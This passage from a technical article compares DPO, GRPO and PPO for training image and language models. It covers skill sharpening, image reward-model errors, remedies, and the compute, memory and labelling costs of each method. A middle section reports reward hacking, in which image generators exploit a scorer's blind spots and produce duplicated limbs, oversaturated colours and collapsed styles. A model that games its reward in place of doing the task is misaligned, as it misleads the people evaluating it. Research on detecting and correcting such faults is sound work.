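| Skill | Success on one attempt, before → after | Prompts solved within 32 attempts, before → after | Attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
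| Single object | 84% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% → 95% | 99% → 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% → 94% | 99% → 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% → 89% | 96% → 97% | 5 |
| Colours on the right objects | 37% → 79% | 90% → 98% | 8 |
| Position | 16% → 94% | 69% → 100% | more than 128 |

On the first four skills, the starting model could already solve almost every prompt, and training made success more reliable, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. But the starting model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 position prompts, and the trained model solved those prompts 93% of the time, which they call unlocking. On these prompts, the starting model drew both objects in 28% of its pictures, but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those. After training, the arrangement was right 98% of the time.

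GRPO learns from differences within a group, so a group with no correct arrangement gives it no correct example to reinforce. In groups of 24, only 1.5% will contain no success if a prompt succeeds 16% of the time, but 62% will contain none if it succeeds 2% of the time. Zhang and Liu suggest that the model learns position from the easier prompts and applies it to the harder ones, because all prompts share one network.

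Their own smaller training runs support this account, though each used only one seed. After training on 26,000 pictures for position prompts, one attempt by the trained model was only as likely to succeed as two or three attempts by the starting model. After 78,000 pictures, the trained model succeeded in 45% of attempts at previously unsolved prompts when both objects had appeared in training, but in only 11% when one had not and 14% when neither had. Even reinforcement learning on fresh pictures does not immediately transfer a skill to unfamiliar objects.

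Training may not be necessary for the sharpened skills. Using the same detector to choose the best of eight pictures from the starting model recovered 90% of the gain on everything except position, where it recovered 41%. A developer who keeps a good scorer can therefore get much of the improvement by using extra computation at generation time. However, these figures all come from the detector that supplied the reward, and it makes mistakes. For example, it rejected pictures of "a purple bear" because the bear looked like a toy.

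### What image reward models get wrong

Learned reward models are reasonably good at predicting which of two pictures people will prefer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, tested several on four datasets of human choices. Average accuracy ranged from about 62% for two earlier scorers built from diffusion models to 75% for HPSv3, with ImageReward at 65%. But the models' errors are systematic, and a generator trained on their scores can learn to exploit those errors.

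Reward models often miss physical flaws. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with an obvious flaw. ImageReward scored the clean picture higher in 68% of pairs, HPS in 53%, hardly better than chance, and a widely used aesthetic predictor in only 42%. An object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because it still recognises a misshapen object, such as a bent tennis racket.

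When Janus-Pro was trained with reinforcement learning, flaws such as duplicated limbs and merged bodies appeared with every scorer tested. Other flaws depended on the scorer. HPS led to bright, oversaturated pictures, while an object detector led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. Combining the two scorers helped only partly.

HPS also encourages a smooth, glossy style. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how this limits FLUX, a strong open generator. The style column shows how much of the requested range of artistic styles the model could produce.

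| Policy | HPS score | GenEval | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 |
| DanceGRPO, trained on HPS | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on HPS | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 |
| D²-Align, trained on adjusted HPS | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 |

DanceGRPO is another version of GRPO for image models. CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Flow-GRPO raised the HPS score the most, but it lost three-quarters of its style coverage and became much worse at following GenEval's prompts. It also tended to produce nearly identical faces when the prompts specified different people.

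Liu, Yang and colleagues saw two other faults late in a run that used their own reward model. The generator sometimes added people that the prompt did not mention, and it drifted towards an anime style when the prompt named no style. They give examples but do not report how often either fault occurred. A separate scorer's ratings rose with the reward early in training but later stalled or fell, much as in the over-optimisation experiments on text.

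Generated pictures can become less varied even when the scorer judges them correctly. In Zhang and Liu's tests, the average difference between pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after Flow-GRPO. Some of that drop is harmless, because the model made fewer wrong pictures, which vary in many ways. But the drop was largest on position prompts, where the model had come to use one stock layout.

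### Remedies for the scorer and the training

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest remedy. Gao and colleagues found that it gave language models little more protection than stopping training early, but the evidence is more favourable for images. Zhang and Liu compared released Flow-GRPO models trained with and without the penalty. The models scored almost the same on GenEval, at 91% and 92% under the strict rule. But the model trained without the penalty gave every picture the same pale background, and its success rate fell by more than 10 points on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the model trained with the penalty.

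The penalty can also slow learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward for 2,000 steps and scored the results with HPSv3, which it did not use in training.

| Policy | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty and unscaled advantages | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
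| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

"Unscaled advantages" are advantages that are not divided by the group's standard deviation. That division can turn a trivial difference into a strong signal. For example, four pictures that score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 get the same advantages as four that score 0, 0, 0 and 1. Dropping the division alone raised HPSv3 slightly, from 6.73 to 6.91, without a KL penalty.

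GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose scores look least trustworthy, which are those the main scorer ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It also updates the reference model during training and gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unpenalised GRPO and kept most of the HPSv3 score. It also increased variety, but this gain is less impressive because GARDO rewards a closely related measure of variety during training.

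Other remedies correct the reward itself. HPS compares a numerical representation of the picture with one of the prompt. Chen, Hu and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture. Their method, D²-Align, learns an adjustment to the prompt's representation while the generator is frozen, then trains the generator on the adjusted score. In the FLUX experiment, this gave up some of the HPS gain, but style coverage ended higher than before training. Participants in the researchers' user study also preferred D²-Align.

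Hong, Kao and colleagues instead added a second scorer, ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that a general-purpose vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. They used an automatic procedure to refine the wording of the question on about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward picked the clean picture in 80% of the test pairs, though that figure may be too high if the same pictures were used to refine the question.

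The training results are more convincing. On the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training with HPS lowered the realism rating GPT-4o gave the images from 0.547 to 0.475. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. The aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 with HPS alone to 0.582 with both, probably because the colours were less vivid. Developers can add a second reward to correct a fault that the first one misses, but they first have to look at the pictures and notice the fault.

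### Whether Diffusion-DPO avoids these faults

Offline Diffusion-DPO has an advantage when people have labelled the pairs. No scorer grades the policy's outputs during training, so training does not push the policy towards pictures that exploit a scorer's errors. A person comparing two pictures can also notice mistakes that HPS would miss, such as a third leg.

If the people who labelled Pick-a-Pic slightly favoured vivid colours or attractive faces, Diffusion-DPO can learn that preference directly from their choices and exaggerate it. PickScore, a common metric for evaluating finished image models, may not reveal this bias because it was trained on the same dataset and may favour the same features. A high PickScore is therefore weak evidence that a Diffusion-DPO policy has avoided bias. Human ratings, as in the SDXL test, are a better check, although the raters may also like glossy pictures.

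The advantage mostly disappears when a reward model labels the pairs. Tong and colleagues used HPS to pick the best and worst images from larger sets. Going from four images to eight raised DPO's T2I-CompBench score from 53.9 to 55.2, but with sixteen it fell to 52.9, and GenEval fell from 77.3 to 75.3. The more images a flawed reward model scores, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one is overrated. DPO can therefore over-optimise a reward model even when that model is only used to label pairs before training.

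Removing the reward model does not preserve variety, because DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, which concentrates on high-reward outputs when $\beta$ is small.

The measurements of flaws, glossiness and lost variety above come mainly from policies trained with reinforcement learning, so they do not show how often Diffusion-DPO produces the same faults. A fair test would use one set of human-labelled pairs both to train a Diffusion-DPO policy and to fit a reward model for training another policy with GRPO. People could then count the deformed bodies and the figures that were not in the prompt in each policy's pictures.

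Developers can combine the two methods. Alibaba trained Ovis-Image, a text-to-image model designed to render written words well, with DPO and then GRPO, the same order as in several language-model recipes. The order makes sense because DPO can teach the model general preferences from a fixed set of pairs before GRPO works on the mistakes it still makes. But the GRPO stage needs a scorer, so developers still have to find and fix the scorer's blind spots.

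## What each method costs

DPO's advocates also argue that it needs fewer resources than RLHF. Preference training requires memory, computation, labels and engineers' time. How much DPO saves depends on which of these is scarce, and on whether the alternative is PPO or GRPO.

### Memory

Training a parameter takes much more memory than using it. A common setup stores each weight as a 2-byte copy for fast calculation and a 4-byte copy for accuracy. It also stores a 2-byte gradient and two 4-byte running averages, which the optimiser uses to set the size of each update. That makes 16 bytes per trained parameter, whereas a frozen parameter needs only the 2-byte copy. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB to train and 14 GB to hold frozen.

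| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
| GRPO or online DPO, with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| SimPO or ORPO | Policy | None | 112 GB |

These figures assume all the models are the same size. Fitting the reward model also takes 112 GB, but developers do this before they train the policy, so it does not raise peak memory use.

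Most of PPO's extra memory goes to the value network. GRPO uses 112 GB less than PPO, and DPO uses only 14 GB less than GRPO. On GPUs with 80 GB each, PPO needs at least four and every other method in the table needs at least two. With a checkable reward, GRPO needs the same 126 GB as DPO.

The table leaves out the working memory needed for generation and the activations, which are the intermediate results a network stores while it processes a batch. These can take up more memory than the models, and in diffusion models they can rule out training on a whole denoising sequence at once. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, used up to 89 GiB on each of eight GPUs, or about 711 GiB in total.

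Developers can reduce the memory for the models in several ways:

- **Smaller scorers.** A reward model with 1 billion parameters cuts GRPO's total from 140 GB to 128 GB. If PPO's value network is also that small, PPO needs 144 GB instead of 252 GB.
- **Adapters.** Developers can freeze the whole model and train a small set of added weights. With an adapter of 70 million parameters, DPO needs about 15 GB, because switching the adapter off gives the reference model for free. PPO needs about 44 GB if the value network and reward model have their own copies of the base model, but only about 16 GB if all of them share one copy and use different adapters.
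- **Precomputed reference probabilities.** DPO's outputs are fixed, so developers can run the reference model over them once, save the probabilities and unload the model. This cuts DPO's total to 112 GB. PPO and GRPO can't do this because their outputs don't exist yet.

Lambert says precomputing the reference probabilities cuts peak memory by about 50%, but in this example it cuts peak memory by 11%. The reduction would reach 50% only if the reference model used about as much memory as everything else combined, which is unlikely when developers train all of the policy's weights.

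Removing the reference model also saves time. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four A100 GPUs took 4 hours 20 minutes with DPO and 3 hours 11 minutes with SimPO, which has no reference model.

### Why generating outputs is expensive

A training step on an existing answer needs only one forward and one backward pass, because the network can process all the answer's tokens at once. To write a new answer, the network has to produce the tokens one at a time, and the GPU reads the model's weights from memory again for each token. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token answer means reading 14 GB a thousand times. Memory speed therefore often limits generation, rather than the calculation speed that usually limits training. Generating many answers together lets them share each read, but *Data-Efficient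 RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) still found generation much slower than a training step on a batch of the same size.

Ordinary online training can't update the policy until the longest answer in the batch is finished. *History Rhymes* (2025) describes a step in which the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

Generation takes a larger share of training time as answers get longer. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% for GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model once batches are large. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model used 33 GPU-hours for generation (69% of the total) and 15 for updates. *History Rhymes* found 84% for a coding model and 91% for a maths model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with a limit of 32,000 or more.

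Scoring outputs usually takes less compute than generating them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared scoring by a language model with scoring by simple rules. When scoring overlapped with generation, the language model made each training step 43.5% longer, or 7.7% longer with a more efficient scorer. The language model also needed extra hardware.

### Measured training costs

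He, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the most useful comparison in *Ultra-DPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Anthropic's dialogue data with four H100 GPUs. The table gives GPU-hours, excluding the supervised fine-tuning that all three methods share.

| Stage | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the reward model | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Training the policy | 18.7 | 18.1 | 45.6 |
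| Total | 18.7 | 30.6 | 58.1 |

PPO cost 3.1 times as much as DPO, and GRPO cost 1.6 times as much. The whole difference between DPO and GRPO came from fitting the reward model, so a developer who already had a suitable one would have paid about the same for either method. Generation was cheap here because answers were limited to 256 tokens.

The extra computation didn't always give a better policy. On the dialogue data, DPO's answers beat those of the fine-tuned model 84.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GRPO and 79.8% for PPO. On UltraFeedback, DPO had the lowest length-adjusted win rate, at 68.7%, compared with 73.3% for GRPO and 72.8% for PPO.

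Reinforcement learning takes relatively more compute in other reports. For a 27-billion-parameter model, *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026) lists 1,218 GPU-hours for DPO and 2,386 for GRPO. For adapters trained on information-extraction tasks, *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates 33 hours on one GPU for DPO and 80 hours on two to four GPUs for GRPO, which is roughly five to ten times as many GPU-hours.

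*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a developers' report on two models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, gives 283 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and DPO combined and 1,697 for reinforcement learning. The rewards were checkable, so none of the reinforcement learning time was spent training a reward model. DPO raised the average benchmark score by 10.2 points on the smaller model and 2.3 on the larger. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points on the smaller model and 9.0 on the larger, so its heavy use of compute was much better justified on the larger model.

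*Olmo 3* gives figures for a larger project. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, or at most 1,150 GPU-hours per setting. The best reinforcement learning run later continued for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At the paper's price of $2 per GPU-hour, a DPO run cost about $2,300 and the extra reinforcement learning about $226,000. The larger sum is about 8% of the estimated $2.75 million cost of training the original model, most of which went on pretraining.

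Raheja and Pochhi say PPO costs 4 to 8 times as much as supervised fine-tuning and DPO 1.5 times as much, but give no measurements to support this. The measured ratios vary too much for any single figure to be reliable. Longer answers, more outputs per prompt and more training steps all make reinforcement learning more expensive, whether or not the reward is learned.

### What online DPO still saves

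Online DPO and GRPO both remove PPO's value network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts three models for online DPO, one more than for offline DPO. With a reward model the same size as the policy, online DPO needs the same 140 GB as GRPO, and it still requires training that reward model.

Online DPO also has to generate its own outputs, often more than it trains on. In *Humanline* (2025), the policy generated eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts in every round of online DPO. A reward model scored all 8,192, and only the best and worst answers to each prompt could form a pair.

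Training on two answers instead of eight reduces the compute needed for updates. If the GRPO run in *Self-Aligned Reward* had used groups of eight, training on only two answers from each group would have cut the updates from 15 GPU-hours to about 4. Generation would still have taken 33 GPU-hours, so the total would have fallen by about 24%.

Semi-online DPO makes generation easier to organise because the generating model gets new weights less often. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* points out that many machines can then write answers independently, which shortens the wait without reducing the number of answers.

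Offline DPO also uses compute for generation if developers make the pairs with their own model. But they can generate the pairs once and reuse them for every setting they try, whereas an online method generates new outputs in every run. The quality gains from fresh outputs therefore have to justify the extra compute in each tuning run.

He and colleagues tried to get some of those gains without a reward model, using a method called Ultra-DPO. It combines ordinary DPO on human preference pairs with training on the policy's own outputs, scored by the policy's implicit reward. It took 27.9 GPU-hours, 49% more than DPO and slightly less than GRPO, and won 87.8% of comparisons on the dialogue data. The implicit reward matched GPT-5.2's choice on only 54% to 60% of new pairs, so Ultra-DPO gives the training on the policy's own outputs a small weight.

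### Labels and the reuse of a reward model

New human labels can cost far more than training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of a human preference label at about $1 or more as of 2026, and that of an AI label at less than $0.01. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports a lower estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Its labelling was also slow, with fewer than 20 annotators producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months.

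The 170,000 pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data would cost $170,000 to label at $1 each. At $2 per GPU-hour, a DPO run in He and colleagues' experiment cost about $37 and a PPO run about $116. Choosing DPO would save $79, enough for 79 labels. Computing costs matter much more to a developer who uses a free public dataset.

DPO can learn only from the human-labelled pairs themselves, while a reward model fitted to the same pairs can also score new outputs. Developers can use the reward model to filter other datasets, select answers and compare finished policies, though they should use a different scorer to evaluate a policy that was trained with this one.

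A simple calculation shows when this reuse pays for itself. Let $F$ be the cost of fitting the reward model, $s$ its cost of scoring a pair, and $h$ the price of a label from another source. Let $q$ be how useful a reward-model label is compared with one of those labels. Labelling $N$ pairs with the reward model costs $F+sN$. Getting equally useful labels from the other source means labelling $qN$ pairs, at a cost of $hqN$. The two are equal when

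$$N=\frac{F}{qh-s}.$$

Fitting the reward model cost about $25 in He and colleagues' experiment. Scoring two 500-token answers with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 trillion operations, which an H100 completes in well under a second, so $s$ is close to zero. The table shows how many new pairs the reward model must label to recover the $25 cost.

| Alternative | If its labels are equally useful ($q=1$) | If they are a tenth as useful ($q=0.1$) |
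|---|---|---|
| Human labels at $1 | 25 | 250 |
| Human labels at $0.10 | 250 | 2,500 |
| AI labels at $0.01 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

If engineers spend $4,000 worth of time building and checking the reward model, $F$ rises to about $4,025 and the first column becomes roughly 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 pairs. The online run of some 47,000 pairs described earlier would then cost $47,000 with human labels at $1, about $4,025 with a reward model and $470 with an AI judge. At that volume, building a reward model is much cheaper than paying people for labels, but an AI judge can be cheaper still until the developer has done many such runs.

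The calculation applies only if the extra labels improve the policy. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts and gained half a point or less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* added 12 million unfiltered pairs to a smaller starting set when training a reward model, with almost no benefit. Performance improved steadily when the added pairs were curated. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and automatic methods curated tens of millions more. A long run may also need new human labels to retrain the reward model.

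### Tuning, failed runs and engineering

Online reinforcement learning has more parts that can fail. Developers have to run a fast generation system, keep its weights up to date, score the outputs and coordinate all this with training. Good engineering greatly reduces the cost. *Olmo 3* reports that better methods and software made reinforcement learning four times as fast. The team still lost at least one day of a five-day run to instability, although cluster problems also delayed its DPO runs.

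Failed reinforcement learning runs can use more computing time than the whole DPO stage. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, three failed attempts with the larger model raised the reinforcement learning total from 1,697 to 2,472 GPU-hours. The extra 775 hours were 2.7 times the combined total for fine-tuning and DPO. The developers had so little computing time that they ran each successful stage only once per model and did no systematic tuning.

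PPO needed several changes before He and colleagues could use it as a baseline. They trained the value network alone for 50 steps before updating the policy, replaced per-token rewards with a single reward for the whole answer, and penalised answers that never ended. Even with these changes, PPO's win rate varied most across three runs on the dialogue data, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for GRPO, 1.8 for online DPO and 0.5 for offline DPO. Online DPO varied almost as much as GRPO, which suggests that replacing the reinforcement learning algorithm does not remove all the instability, though three runs are too few to measure this precisely.

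Defenders of RLHF can reply that DPO needs tuning too. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, a model trained with the best combination would beat one trained with the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst combinations left the model worse than it was before DPO.

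Settings that worked well for one model or dataset did not reliably work well for another. The best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were the worst of the nine tested on the 4-billion-parameter model. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best settings for one preference dataset were the worst for another. The reference model also matters. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, DPO's rate of safe answers depended heavily on the data used to train the starting model.

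DPO's validation loss was a poor guide to good settings, though it takes the least compute to check. On average, choosing the settings with the lowest loss gave results about halfway between the best and worst available. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend judging the policies' outputs on several chat benchmarks. Their DPO runs took about 8,450 GPU-hours, and evaluating the policies took another 3,400.

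Short trial runs reduce the compute needed to choose settings. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings was already similar to the final one, especially for the smaller models. A developer could train with each of nine settings for 30% of a run and finish only the best, which would take as much compute as 3.4 full runs instead of nine.

Tuning also reduces a reward model's share of the total compute, because developers can fit it once and use it in every run. With He and colleagues' figures, trying 15 settings would take about 281 GPU-hours with DPO, 283 with GRPO and 696 with PPO. DPO's compute advantage over GRPO almost disappears in this example, though DPO still uses far less than PPO. With the long answers of reasoning models, each GRPO run would take much more compute, and DPO would keep its advantage.
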